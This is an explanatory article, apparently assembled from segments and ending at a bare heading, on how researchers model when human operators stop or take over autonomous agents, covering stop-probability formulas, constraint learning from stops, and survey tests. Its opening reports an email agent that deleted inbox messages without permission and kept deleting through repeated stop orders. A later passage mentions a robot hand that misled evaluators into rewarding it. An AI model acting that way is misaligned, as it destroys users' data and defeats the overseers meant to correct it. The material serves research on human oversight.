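# How models predict when human operators override autonomous agents

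## What a model of human override has to specify

Models of human override predict when an operator, the person supervising an autonomous agent, will stop the agent or take over from it. The agent may be a robot arm, a car or a program that works through someone's email. An override either ends the run (a stop) or puts the operator in control (a takeover). Most of these models come from robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), and they are usually formulas for the probability of an override at a given moment. In many of them, that probability rises with the harm the operator expects if the agent carries on.

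An override model tries to predict when an operator will decide to stop an agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had an agent called OpenClaw running on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox and to do nothing until she told it to. By her own account, quoted in Willison (2026), the inbox was so large that the program condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction. It began deleting. At 6:00 PM she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she objected, at 6:02 she ordered it to stop, and at 6:03 she repeated the order in capitals. The deletions continued, and she ran to the computer to kill the processes by hand. She had presumably decided by 6:02 that what the agent would do next was worse than an unfinished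 clean-up.

Designers want to predict overrides partly because an override is evidence of what people regard as dangerous. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) reason in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that if someone switches a robot off in a panic, the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do has a very low reward. But a well-timed stop comes before the feared event, so the learner has to work out which of the states ahead the operator had in mind. That depends on how early this operator tends to stop. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) wrote a probability model of the stop for this purpose in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) point out in *MILE* that the absence of an override is also evidence, because an operator who leaves the robot alone has judged its actions good enough. Neither signal reveals much on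 its own, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists emergency stops among the kinds of feedback that can supplement a reward model but cannot produce one alone.

Developers also need simulated operators, because trials with real ones are slow and expensive. They test most learning methods this way, but a method tuned to an unrealistic supervisor may fail with a real one. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) ranked six learning algorithms under three simulated supervisors and compared each ranking with the ranking under real supervisors. The simulated supervisor whose timing rule they had tuned on human data gave the same ranking as the real ones (a rank correlation of 1.0), and the other two agreed less well. Six algorithms is a small sample, but the result suggests that the choice of override model can change which algorithm looks best.

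The remaining use is planning supervision. Roboticists call the number of robots one person can control "fan-out", and *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) reviews several ways of raising it. In *Scaled Autonomy* (2019), Swamy, Reddy and colleagues trained a model on an operator's choices among a few robots to predict which one that operator would take over. They then used the model in a larger fleet to switch the operator to the predicted robot. In their simulation, the model picked the same robot as the simulated operator 79% of the time, against 32% for a classifier that judged each robot separately. Twelve participants, each managing twelve robots, did significantly better with the model's help than without it.

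### Expected future harm

Most of the models start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step under uncertainty. At each step the agent is in a state s, which describes the situation, and takes an action a. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) defines it as a mapping from every state to a probability distribution over the available actions. Each step also yields a reward, and the agent tries to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

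A constraint function c measures harm separately from reward, giving each state and action a value of zero if there is no violation and a positive value for the seriousness of the violation otherwise. The function can be an indicator, 1 inside an unsafe region and 0 elsewhere, or it can vary with the distance to the region's boundary. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows for both. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent must find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total violation stays under a set limit. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), the standard book on such problems, covers a single controller that minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on others.

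In that setting the expected violation is a limit on the agent. An override model uses the same quantity to describe what is going on in the operator's mind. Expected future harm from state s is

D(s) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ],

with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Here c(s_t, a_t) is the violation t steps from now, t = 0 is the present step, and s_0 is the present state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks harm that lies ahead: one step away it counts γ times its full size, two steps away γ² times. Σ adds the shrunken violations together. E takes the average over everything the operator is unsure of, both chance events and the agent's behaviour, on the supposition that nobody overrides the agent. D is not a probability. If c is 1 at every step for ever and γ is 0.8, then D is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

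### What the formula leaves open

Two researchers can both write down D(s) and still predict quite different behaviour, because the formula says nothing about where its ingredients come from.

The first thing to specify is harm. Korkmaz and Bıyık imagine a household robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. The person watching probably intervenes if the jar is glass and probably doesn't if it is plastic, although the robot's motion is identical. The constraint function c has to represent that difference. It also determines which kinds of override the model can explain. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) write in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that people step in over lack of progress and personal preferences as well as safety. If c counts only collisions, a robot dithering harmlessly in a corner has D = 0, and the model can only treat a takeover there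 as noise.

The average in D also requires a forecast policy, meaning the behaviour the operator expects of the agent. This forecast may be wrong. Yue evidently expected an agent that would ask first, but her agent no longer had that instruction. Poletti and colleagues therefore let π in their formula stand for either the agent's real policy or the policy the person believes it has. Korkmaz and Bıyık go further and make the person's mental model a separate object, since in their setting the operator has to decide before seeing the robot's next action. Expecting a competent robot does not necessarily make people more patient with it. Wang and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment of theirs, people tended to intervene earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot appeared more competent.

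A model must also specify the continuation policy, which is whoever or whatever it assumes will act after the next step. The value of an action depends on what follows it, and a clumsy move does little harm if a careful driver takes over immediately afterward. Swamy and colleagues made this assumption explicit in their simulation by scoring each robot as the value of letting the user's policy run from the current state onward, minus the value of letting the robot's policy run. In many formulas, the same assumption is implicit in a single symbol for the value of an action.

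An override also takes effort, causes delay or means abandoning work. Korkmaz and Bıyık subtract an intervention cost from the expected benefit, so when intervening is hard, the person acts only if the benefit is large. In their simulations, they tuned this value until interventions made up less than 30% of the steps. That is convenient for an experiment, but it doesn't establish the value for any actual person.

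A model must also specify what happens after the override, because the operator compares the likely results of stepping in and of not stepping in. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019) and in Poletti and colleagues' work, the supervisor's emergency stop resets the agent. In Jeon and colleagues' work, a robot that is switched off stays where it is for the remaining time. People and web agents often take turns on a task, so *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) records how often the agent acts again after a person steps in. Setting harm after a stop to zero is reasonable for a robot arm but probably wrong for a car that stops on a motorway.

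Finally, a rule based on D(s) alone ignores how the agent reached s. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead let the probability of intervening depend on recent history, and they treat when a person intervenes as a separate problem from what the person does once in control.

### Discounting as a run that may end

The parameter γ sets how far ahead the operator looks, and it can be read as the probability that the run continues after each step. Suppose the operator does not discount future violations but thinks the run may end for outside reasons, whatever the agent does. The run reaches the step t places ahead with probability γ^t, so a violation there adds γ^t times its expected size to the total. Summing over all steps gives exactly D. The length of the run follows a geometric distribution with an average of 1/(1 − γ) steps, including the present one. This average is 5 steps at γ = 0.8 and 50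 at γ = 0.98.

Dewanto and Gallagher take the identity from Puterman's 1994 textbook. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a random end of this kind, to replace the separate safety requirements at each future step with a single discounted requirement.

Dewanto and Gallagher note that the identity requires the end of the run to be independent of states and actions. One of their examples of an outside ending is someone shutting down a robot, which fits only if the person's reasons are unrelated to what the robot is doing. An operator who stops the agent because it is heading for trouble breaks the condition. D therefore has to be defined as if no override happens. The random end in the formula represents a power cut or the close of the working day, and the operator's own stop has to be added separately.

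Taking γ literally as the chance that the process survives each step also gives values that seem far too high for people. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. This gives a γ of about 0.999998, so harm ten steps away would keep almost all its weight. If an operator's behaviour fits a γ of 0.8, the likely reasons are impatience, doubt about forecasts of the more distant future, or the fact that the operator can still stop the agent at the next step. Poletti and colleagues treat γ as a property of the person, which need not equal the discount factor in the agent's own task.

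An alternative to discounting is to add up violations over a fixed number of steps, as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. An operator modeled this way gives full weight to every violation within those steps and ignores any after them.

### Noise in the decision

People do not always pick the option they value more, so the models return probabilities. The commonest form is the logistic, or Boltzmann, choice, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). With only two options this becomes

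P(override) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference)),

where the difference is the value of overriding minus the value of letting the agent run. If β is 1 and the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73. The rationality coefficient β says how reliably the person picks the better option. Its limits appear in lecture slides, the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit*: at β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without bound the better option always wins. Jeon and colleagues defend the form by deriving it as the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) for a person who on average settles for a nearly optimal result.

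The main alternative, the probit, adds normally distributed error to the comparison. The probability of an override is then Φ(difference − intervention cost), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.84 with no intervention cost and 0.5 with an intervention cost of 1.

Most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.84 comes from scale. With β at 1.7, the logistic gives 0.85 for the same difference, and the two curves are hard to tell apart across the middle of the range but differ in the tails. When letting the agent run is better by 3 units, the probability of a needless override at each step is 0.0013 under the probit and 0.006 under the logistic with the same β. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one needless override in a hundred such steps is 13% under the probit and 46% under the logistic. The choice of curve therefore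 matters to a modeller who expects long uneventful runs.

Choices alone also cannot separate β from the units of value, because doubling every value and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. An estimate of β is therefore meaningful only if the modeller has defined one unit of harm.

Some of what a model treats as noise may be disagreement between people. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators applied the same rubric to records of autonomous agents, and their agreement on where to intervene was only slightly above chance. If a single β were fitted to their pooled answers, three consistent people with different thresholds would look much like one erratic person.

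### The corridor example

A small example makes it possible to compare models on the same numbers. An agent walks down a corridor towards a hazard n steps away. Entering the hazard costs 1, once, and nothing else in the corridor costs anything. The operator believes with probability q that the agent will enter. If it does turn away, it turns only at the last step, so until then a safe agent and an unsafe one look exactly alike and watching gives the operator no reason to revise q. The only possible violation lies n steps ahead, and therefore

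D = q·γ^n.

With q = 1 and γ = 0.8, D is 0.107 ten steps from the hazard, 0.512 at three steps and 0.8 at one step. If γ is read as the chance that the run continues after each step, the operator at ten steps is certain that the agent would enter the hazard but sees an 11% chance that the run will last that long. Each step closer multiplies D by 1.25, although the agent has done nothing new.

The table compares these values with three variations. One halves q. Another replaces discounting with a five-step window that includes the current step, to match the average run length at γ = 0.8. The last keeps γ at 0.8 but changes the continuation policy so that an ideal controller takes over after the agent's next step.

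| Steps to hazard | q = 1, γ = 0.8 | q = 0.5, γ = 0.8 | q = 1, window of five steps | q = 1, γ = 0.8, ideal controller after next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.054 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.256 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |

The window makes the harm that the operator foresees jump instead of rising gradually. The operator sees none of it when the agent is ten steps from the hazard and all of it at three. The ideal controller has a stronger effect. Because it can always turn away at the last step, another step forward looks harmless until the agent is right in front of the hazard, even to an operator who is certain that the agent would walk in if left alone.

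## Stopping in proportion to expected future violations

Poletti and colleagues turn expected future harm directly into the probability of a stop. They assume that the agent will go on acting under its own policy, so a hazard ten steps away already counts for something. In state s, under policy π, the probability that the operator stops the agent is

P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α D(s)).

The sensitivity α > 0 sets how strongly expected harm raises the chance of a stop. Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin (2023) call it the supervisor's "worriedness" in the poster *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback*. In the corridor with α = 1 and γ = 0.8, an operator who is certain that the agent will enter the hazard (q = 1) has a 10% chance of stopping the agent ten steps from the hazard, 40% at three steps and 55% at one step.

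### What the shape of the curve implies

When αD is small, 1 − exp(−αD) is almost equal to αD, so doubling the expected harm nearly doubles the chance of a stop. As αD grows, the curve flattens, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The same expression gives the probability of at least one event when events occur at random and αD is their average number. We can therefore imagine an operator who becomes alarmed at random moments, more often as expected harm grows, and presses the button the first time it happens.

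With no expected violations, exp(0) is 1 and the chance of a stop is exactly zero. The model therefore rules out stops by an operator who expects no violation. An operator can still stop a harmless agent, but only after misjudging it. A logistic rule leaves some chance of a mistake at every step. This difference matters most when a learner infers dangers from stops. If a supervisor presses the button by accident, or because the robot is slow, the learner has to place a violation somewhere on the agent's expected path, because the formula allows no other reason for the stop.

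Under the formula, the operator also loses nothing by stopping the agent, so any harm, however small, can lead to a stop. If D stays at 0.001, the chance of a stop is only 0.1% per step, but over 5,000 steps the chance of at least one stop is 99.3%. A real supervisor would probably let such an agent finish its job. The formula also leaves out how valuable the job is and how nearly complete it is. It leaves out harm that has already happened, unlike models in which the operator reacts to accumulated damage.

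Tschiatschek and colleagues write the formula with a proportionality sign on their poster but with an equals sign in the published paper. If the constant of proportionality were below 1, even a very alarmed operator would sometimes let the agent continue. That might be realistic for an operator who occasionally looks away, but the constant would be one more number to estimate.

### Why stops cannot separate sensitivity from harm

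α and the constraint function c enter the formula only as a product, so stops cannot separate them, just as choices cannot separate β from the units of value. An operator with α = 2 who counts a collision as 1 behaves exactly like an operator with α = 1 who counts it as 2.

A modeller has to fix the scale by assumption. Poletti and colleagues set α to 1 in both their experiment and their survey comparison. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which compares what different kinds of feedback reveal about a reward function, limits the length of the vector of reward weights to 1. Either choice is harmless if the only aim is to predict stops.

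Assuming the wrong α does more harm if the agent then acts on the estimate. In Poletti and colleagues' method, the learner subtracts estimated harm from reward, unit for unit, and looks for the policy with the highest total. Suppose crossing a hazard gains the agent 1.5 units of reward and does 1 unit of harm. If the operator's α is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it will estimate the harm at 2 units and go around. An operator who intervenes more readily than the learner assumes therefore makes the agent more cautious. This may be acceptable, or even desirable, but the extra caution comes from an arbitrary choice of units, and nobody has decided on it.

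γ is easier to recover in principle, because it changes how the chance of a stop grows as the agent approaches. Each step closer multiplies D by 1/γ whatever the value of α. To use this, however, the modeller needs stops at many distances and has to know what the operator expected the agent to do.

### From one step to a whole approach

A designer usually cares less about the chance of a stop at one moment than about whether the operator stops the agent in time. If the operator decides afresh at each step, the probability of no stop is the product of the separate probabilities of not stopping. Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents, so

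P(no stop before the hazard) = exp(−α × the sum of D over the steps of the approach).

In the corridor from n = 10 down to n = 1, with q = 1 and γ = 0.8, the values of D add up to 3.57. With α = 1, the probability of no stop is exp(−3.57), or 2.8%, so the operator stops the agent before the hazard about 97% of the time. The table also includes an operator who believes the agent has only a one in ten chance of entering.

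| Steps to hazard | Stop at this step, q = 1 | Stopped by now, q = 1 | Stop at this step, q = 0.1 | Stopped by now, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 23% | 59% | 3% | 8% |
| 3 | 40% | 88% | 5% | 19% |
| 1 | 55% | 97% | 8% | 30% |

Low chances of a stop at single steps add up quickly. The operator with q = 1 reaches a 50% chance of stopping the agent at a single step only when it is right in front of the hazard, but has stopped most runs by the time the agent is six steps away. A longer corridor would barely change the total, because the extra steps are so far from the hazard that they add almost nothing. Even with an endless approach, D would sum to only 4, and 1.8% of runs would reach the hazard.

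The assumption that an operator decides afresh at each step simplifies the calculation but is doubtful. Someone who has watched calmly at one step will probably remain calm at the next. If an operator's decisions at neighbouring steps are alike, ten steps give fewer independent chances for a stop than the calculation includes, and 97% is too high.

### The effect of step length

The length of a time step also affects the predicted chance of a stop. Suppose the modeller splits each step in the corridor in two without changing the agent's speed, the hazard or the operator. The discount factor must become the square root of 0.8, about 0.894, so that harm a given time away keeps the same weight. If α stays at 1, the operator now has twenty opportunities to stop the agent instead of ten, each with about the same chance of a stop as before. The sum of D rises from 3.57 to 7.56, and the chance of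 a stop before the hazard rises from 97.2% to 99.95%.

The change is easier to see for the operator with q = 0.1. Reducing the step size, which is a software setting, makes this operator appear more than twice as vigilant, with the chance of stopping the agent in time rising from 30% with the original steps to 53% with half-steps and 79% with quarter-steps.

The remedy is to treat α as a rate per second and multiply it by the step length. Halving the step length then lowers α from 1 to 0.5, and the chance for the operator with q = 1 is 97.7%, close to the original figure. The constraint function c may also need rescaling. In the corridor, c adds 1 only once, on entry to the hazard, so shorter steps don't change the total. If c instead adds 1 for every step inside an unsafe region, halving the step length doubles the total unless the modeller also halves c.

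A fitted α is therefore meaningful only for a given step length. If α is fitted to logs with thirty records per second and then used in a simulator that runs at ten steps per second, the simulated operator will be too slow to stop the agent. Fixing α at 1 doesn't avoid the problem. If the operator's behaviour in real time stays the same, a learner that halves its step length and keeps α at 1 will estimate the hazard's cost at a little under half the previous value.

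Other models of human feedback have the same difficulty with reaction time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses a delay parameter for the time between what a trainer sees and the trainer's response. Earlier researchers had found that a delay of six steps (0.2 seconds) suited their task, whereas one step (just over a second) suited the task in the 2019 paper. Poletti and colleagues' formula has no reaction delay, so a slow reaction looks like a low α or a short horizon.

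### Whose policy the formula contains

The formula's π can be either the agent's real policy or the operator's forecast of it, and the choice strongly affects the predicted chance of a stop. For the same agent three steps from the same hazard, that chance is 0.40 if the operator is sure the agent will enter and 0.05 if the operator thinks the chance of entry is one in ten.

Researchers who train agents with praise and criticism have faced the same choice. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes one interpretation of this feedback, in which the trainer rates the current decision against a forecast of future behaviour. The TAMER method bases that forecast on a fixed, ideal policy, so the feedback should not change as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) introduces COACH, which instead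 treats feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than what the agent currently does, so praise for a good action fades once the agent performs it routinely.

The stop formula also depends on the current policy. As the agent learns to avoid a hazard, D falls and stops become rarer, though the hazard is as dangerous as ever. By contrast, *Mo' States Mo' Problems* includes a learned stop trigger that depends only on the state. It stops the agent in states that an expert demonstrator rarely reached. It needs no forecast, and it stops skilled and clumsy agents in the same places.

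The dependence on policy causes trouble when the agent changes faster than the operator's opinion of it. Poletti and colleagues say the teacher updates this opinion after each round, but they give no rule for the update, and the pseudocode on the poster has update steps only for the learner. Suppose the agent in the corridor has learned to turn away at the last step, but the operator is still certain that it will walk in. The operator stops 97% of the runs before the turn, and because a safe agent and an unsafe one look alike until then, those runs can't change the operator's mind. The operator sees the agent turn away in only 2.8% of the runs, so the first time takes about 36 runs on average.

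Misplaced trust leads to collisions instead. If an update makes the agent worse and the operator still believes q = 0.1, the agent enters the hazard in 70% of the runs. The operator presumably notices this and so corrects the belief sooner.

A learner that interprets the stops using its own policy will also misestimate the hazard's cost if the operator is wrong about that policy. If the agent's true chance of entering is 0.1 but the operator believes it is 1, the operator stops the agent as often as the formula predicts for a hazard with ten times the cost, so the learner will estimate ten times the true cost. If the true chance is 1 and the operator believes it is 0.1, the learner will estimate a tenth of the true cost. In the corridor, α, q and the hazard's cost affect the stops only through their product, so the learner cannot tell from stops alone which of them is responsible for how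 often the operator intervenes.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses this kind of error for feedback in general. In one of its examples, a simulated robot hand held itself in front of a ball, and evaluators watching the video sometimes believed it was grasping the ball and rewarded it. The paper proposes modelling what the person believes the system did and assigning the feedback to that behaviour. For stops, this would mean replacing the agent's real policy in D with the operator's forecast. That removes the bias, but someone must first find out what the forecast is, for instance by asking operators what they expect before the agent moves.

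### Learning the constraint function from stops

Poletti and colleagues use the formula mainly to let an agent discover constraints it has never been told about. The agent knows its reward from the beginning but starts with an estimate of zero harm everywhere. It then repeatedly acts, receives feedback and updates its estimate.

While the agent acts, the operator watches and may stop it, which sends it back to its initial state. For each stop, the learner records the state where it happened and the agent's policy at the time. It needs the policy to compute where the agent was heading, and so what the operator may have feared. A second dataset contains states where the operator did not intervene.

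To generalise from a limited number of stops, the learner describes each state and action by features φ(s, a) and assumes that harm is a weighted sum of them, c(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), c*⟩, with unknown weights c*. D is then the sum of the expected discounted totals of each feature, weighted by the same c*. The learner can therefore compute these totals once for a given state and policy and reuse them to test many candidate values of c*.

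The estimation is Bayesian: the learner starts with a prior distribution over c* and revises it with the data. Poletti and colleagues use an exponential prior, which excludes negative harm and favours small values, and a Gamma distribution for the posterior. This pairing is reasonable given the formula because, with a single unknown cost, each step without a stop multiplies the posterior by a decaying exponential in that cost, and each stop multiplies it by something roughly proportional to the cost when the cost is small. Multiplying an exponential by a power gives a Gamma distribution.

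They use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. In its simplest version, the program starts from some value of c* and proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the new value is more probable given the data, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value's probability to the old one's. After many moves, the values visited form a sample from the posterior. The method uses only ratios, so the program doesn't have to compute the total probability of the data.

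In the corridor example, the timing of a stop affects the learner's estimate of the hazard's cost. Suppose the learner knows that its policy enters the hazard, assumes α = 1 and γ = 0.8, and has an exponential prior with a mean cost of 1. If the operator stops the agent ten steps before the hazard, the estimated mean rises to 1.90. If the operator waits until three steps before it, the estimate falls to 0.70, because a hazard with a higher cost would probably have prompted a stop during the seven steps in between.

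That second figure depends on what counts as safe data, which the published paper and the poster define differently. In the paper, the safe dataset covers runs in which the agent received no stop. In the poster's pseudocode, the learner adds every step without a stop, including those in a run that later ended with one. If the seven steps without a stop don't count, the same late stop raises the estimate to 1.66 instead of lowering it to 0.70. The pseudocode is closer to the formula, which gives a probability for each step. It is also more sensitive to reaction delay, since it counts a slow response as evidence of a mild hazard.

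After the estimate, the learner looks for the policy that maximises discounted reward minus estimated harm, then repeats the loop. Although Poletti and colleagues introduce the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, this step sets no limit on total violations, so the agent will accept harm if the reward is large enough.

Even with a correct model of the operator, emergency stops may not fully determine the operator's reward function. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that, when rewards are linear in the features, stops leave more reward functions possible than comparisons between different runs do. A stop compares a run cut short with the same run continued, so it gives information only about what lay ahead on that path. If two features always occur together on the agent's paths, stops cannot show which of them worried the operator.

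Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, found a related problem in agents that learn only from stops, without a known reward. They simulated a supervisor who stopped a lunar lander when it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether. An agent trained with a second method, which also kept it close to its earlier policy, learned to land. Poletti and colleagues' agent is less exposed to this failure because it knows the reward for reaching its goal and has to learn from stops only what to avoid on the way.

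Pronovost and colleagues also delayed the simulated stops by a fixed number of steps. The method that only avoided stops performed worse because it became harder to work out which action had caused each stop. The other method still performed well. Their experiments involved no human operators, but the result is a reason to test Poletti and colleagues' learner with delayed stops too.

Live stops can prevent the harm they report, but somebody has to watch the whole time. Later methods for learning unknown constraints try to reduce this burden. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) learns the definition of safety from sparse feedback. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), the evaluator judges whole trajectories and sees only those that are new to the learner. In many of the test environments, the agent performed nearly as well as one that knew the cost function. Such feedback doesn't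 require a model of when people press a button, but it comes too late to prevent the harm it reports.

### The Safety Gym experiment

Poletti and colleagues tested the loop in Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. A point-shaped agent could turn and drive forwards or backwards on a plane containing one goal and five fixed, evenly spaced hazards. They first trained a standard agent for 500 epochs (rounds of training) to reach the goal as fast as possible, with no instruction to avoid the hazards. The safety-aware version started from this agent and interacted 100 times with a teacher, who gave ten pieces of feedback each time.

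The teacher was a program that issued stops according to the formula with α = 1 and γ = 0.8. Poletti and colleagues compared the safety-aware agent with standard agents trained for 500, 2,500 and 5,500 epochs, averaging over ten episodes of 10,000 steps each. The safety-aware agent collected about five times the cumulative reward of the best standard agent and, according to Tschiatschek and colleagues, violated fewer constraints.

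The agent with more to avoid probably earned more reward because, according to the poster, reaching a hazard resets the environment. An agent that drives into a hazard goes back before it can collect the reward at the goal, so the behavior that keeps it safe in this environment is largely the behavior that earns reward. The factor-of-five gain would probably be smaller, and could even become a loss, in a task where the fastest route to the reward passes through hazards.

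The experiment shows that the learning loop works when the operator behaves exactly as the learner assumes. Because the standard agents could learn about hazards only from the reward, the comparison shows that the feedback was useful, but not that this formula uses it better than a simpler rule, such as marking the area around each stop as dangerous. A teacher with γ = 0.8 also makes the task fairly easy. In a long corridor where a collision is certain, half of this teacher's stops come within eight steps of the hazard, so few possible hazards could have caused the stop.

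The choice of features may matter too. Poletti and colleagues took them from a hidden layer of the network that estimates the agent's future reward, so they did not have to design features by hand. But a network trained to predict reward may not distinguish dangerous positions from safe ones. The resets probably also helped it do this, because they made hazards affect the reward.

### The survey of human stop times

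Poletti and colleagues tested whether people behave as the formula predicts by asking 100 volunteers to judge nine videos in an online survey. Each video showed a 5,000-step episode in which a standard agent started from a different position in the same arena and collided with at most one hazard. For each video, participants said whether they would stop the agent and, if so, at which time step.

The researchers made box plots of the human stop times for four of the nine episodes and added the model's times, with α fixed at 1 and γ set to 0.7, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.98. In three of the four episodes, the median human stop time was very close to, and sometimes the same as, at least one of the model's times. In the second episode, none of the four values of γ produced a match.

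A model that gives a probability of stopping at every step does not determine a single stop time, and Poletti and colleagues do not explain how they obtained one. They could have simulated many operators and taken the median stop time, or taken the first step at which the probability passed some threshold. These rules would give very different results. The next table shows how far from the hazard each would place the stop in a long corridor with q = 1 and α = 1.

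| γ | Median of simulated stops | First step with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 steps before | 1 step before |
| 0.9 | 25 steps before | 3 steps before |
| 0.97 | 127 steps before | 12 steps before |
| 0.98 | 211 steps before | 18 steps before |

A good match at γ = 0.98 therefore doesn't show whether the person reacts about 200 steps ahead or about 20.

The match is also easier to achieve than it may look. Each episode has four markers, one for each value of γ, and success as described requires only one of them to be near the human median. Since γ is a property of the person, the same value should fit the same people in every video. If 0.98 fits one episode and 0.7 another, that is evidence against a stable horizon, even if both plots look good. A modeller could also match the same median with many combinations of γ and α, because doubling α with γ at 0.98 moves the median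 simulated stop about 34 steps earlier.

The spread of the stop times would be a better test of the model than their median. In the long corridor, α shifts the whole distribution earlier or later but hardly changes its width, which depends on γ. At γ = 0.98, the middle half of the simulated stops spans about 78 steps. The vertical axes of the published box plots span as few as 600 steps in the third episode and as many as 2,500 in the second, where the model missed. Most of that spread probably comes from differences between people, or from viewers who saw danger in different parts of the video, rather than from one kind of operator making random decisions.

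Box plots of stop times also leave out everyone who chose not to stop the agent. For each of the nine episodes, Tschiatschek and colleagues plot the shares of viewers who stopped the agent and who let it continue, and these shares could also test the model. With α = 1 and γ at 0.9 or more, the model predicts that an operator who foresees a collision from far away will almost certainly stop the agent before it happens. If a noticeable share of viewers let a colliding agent continue, they either did not foresee the collision or were less sensitive than the model assumes. The survey answers alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because a stop time doesn't show what the viewer expected the agent to do.

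Pooling the answers hides beliefs in another way. Suppose 100 viewers watched the approach from ten steps out. If each gave the agent a one in ten chance of entering the hazard, the model would predict about 30 stops. If ten were certain it would enter and the other ninety were certain it wouldn't, the model would predict about ten stops, even though the average belief is the same.

The survey also differs from live supervision. Participants reported a time step for a recorded episode, with nothing at stake and no need to react in time. Anyone who had seen the collision before answering could use hindsight to choose a stop time. Such answers may reflect what people think an operator should do more than what they would manage themselves.

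Poletti and colleagues analysed individual participants in an extended technical report, which the published paper cites, but the University of Padua's repository page for their work has only the short published version. The individual data matter most for testing the model because γ and α are supposed to describe a person. A researcher could fit both numbers to someone's answers on five of the videos and predict that person's stops on the other four. The formula would then have to predict better than a rule that involves no forecast, such as that people stop the agent once it comes within a certain distance of a hazard.

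## Stopping after harm has accumulated

An operator may also stop an agent because of what it has already done. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, built a model on this idea, the Termination Markov Decision Process or TerMDP. One of their examples is a passenger who interrupts a self-driving car out of discomfort. At step t, the operator stops the agent with probability

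P(stop at step t) = ρ(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_t − b),

where c_i is the cost of the agent's state and action at step i, b is a constant, and ρ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. After a stop, the agent collects no more reward in that run. The formula contains no forecast policy and no discount factor, because nothing in it refers to the future.

The bias b determines how often the operator stops an agent that has done nothing wrong. Tennenholtz and colleagues set b to 6 in their simulations, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.25% per step, or a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps. If every cost is zero, the run simply ends at random at this rate, and the agent faces an ordinary problem with a discount factor of 1 − ρ(−b), here 0.9975. (The paper prints ρ(−b), which is the chance of a stop and presumably a slip.)

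Each extra unit of cost multiplies the odds of a stop by about 2.7, and the chance reaches 50% when the accumulated cost equals b. The logistic function therefore fixes the unit of harm, so the model needs no separate sensitivity. With b = 6, the chances are:

| Accumulated cost | Chance of a stop at each step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 88% |

The first faults have very little effect and the later ones have a large effect, whereas the first units have the largest effect in the formula based on expected harm.

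Tennenholtz and colleagues also allow costs to be negative, so that satisfactory behaviour can offset earlier mistakes. If an agent has six units of faults and four units of credit, its total is 2, and its chance of being stopped falls from 50% to 1.8% per step. The order doesn't affect the sum, so credit can also offset later faults. Such offsetting seems plausible for minor discomfort, but few passengers would overlook a collision because the car had driven well for the previous hour.

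Two agents in the same state, with the same plans, can thus have different chances of being stopped. The operator's rule depends on the whole run, but only through the accumulated cost. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that an agent that knows this cost and its current state can do as well as one that remembers every step.

In the basic model, a fault from the first step still counts in full at the thousandth step. The practical version adds up costs only over a window of recent steps. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) instead shrinks each past cost by a constant factor per step. With a factor of 0.9, the cost of a fault falls to 35% of its original size after ten steps. The framework also allows short overrides after which the agent resumes, but it was tested on simulated film recommendations, not on people supervising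 agents.

### Before and after the hazard

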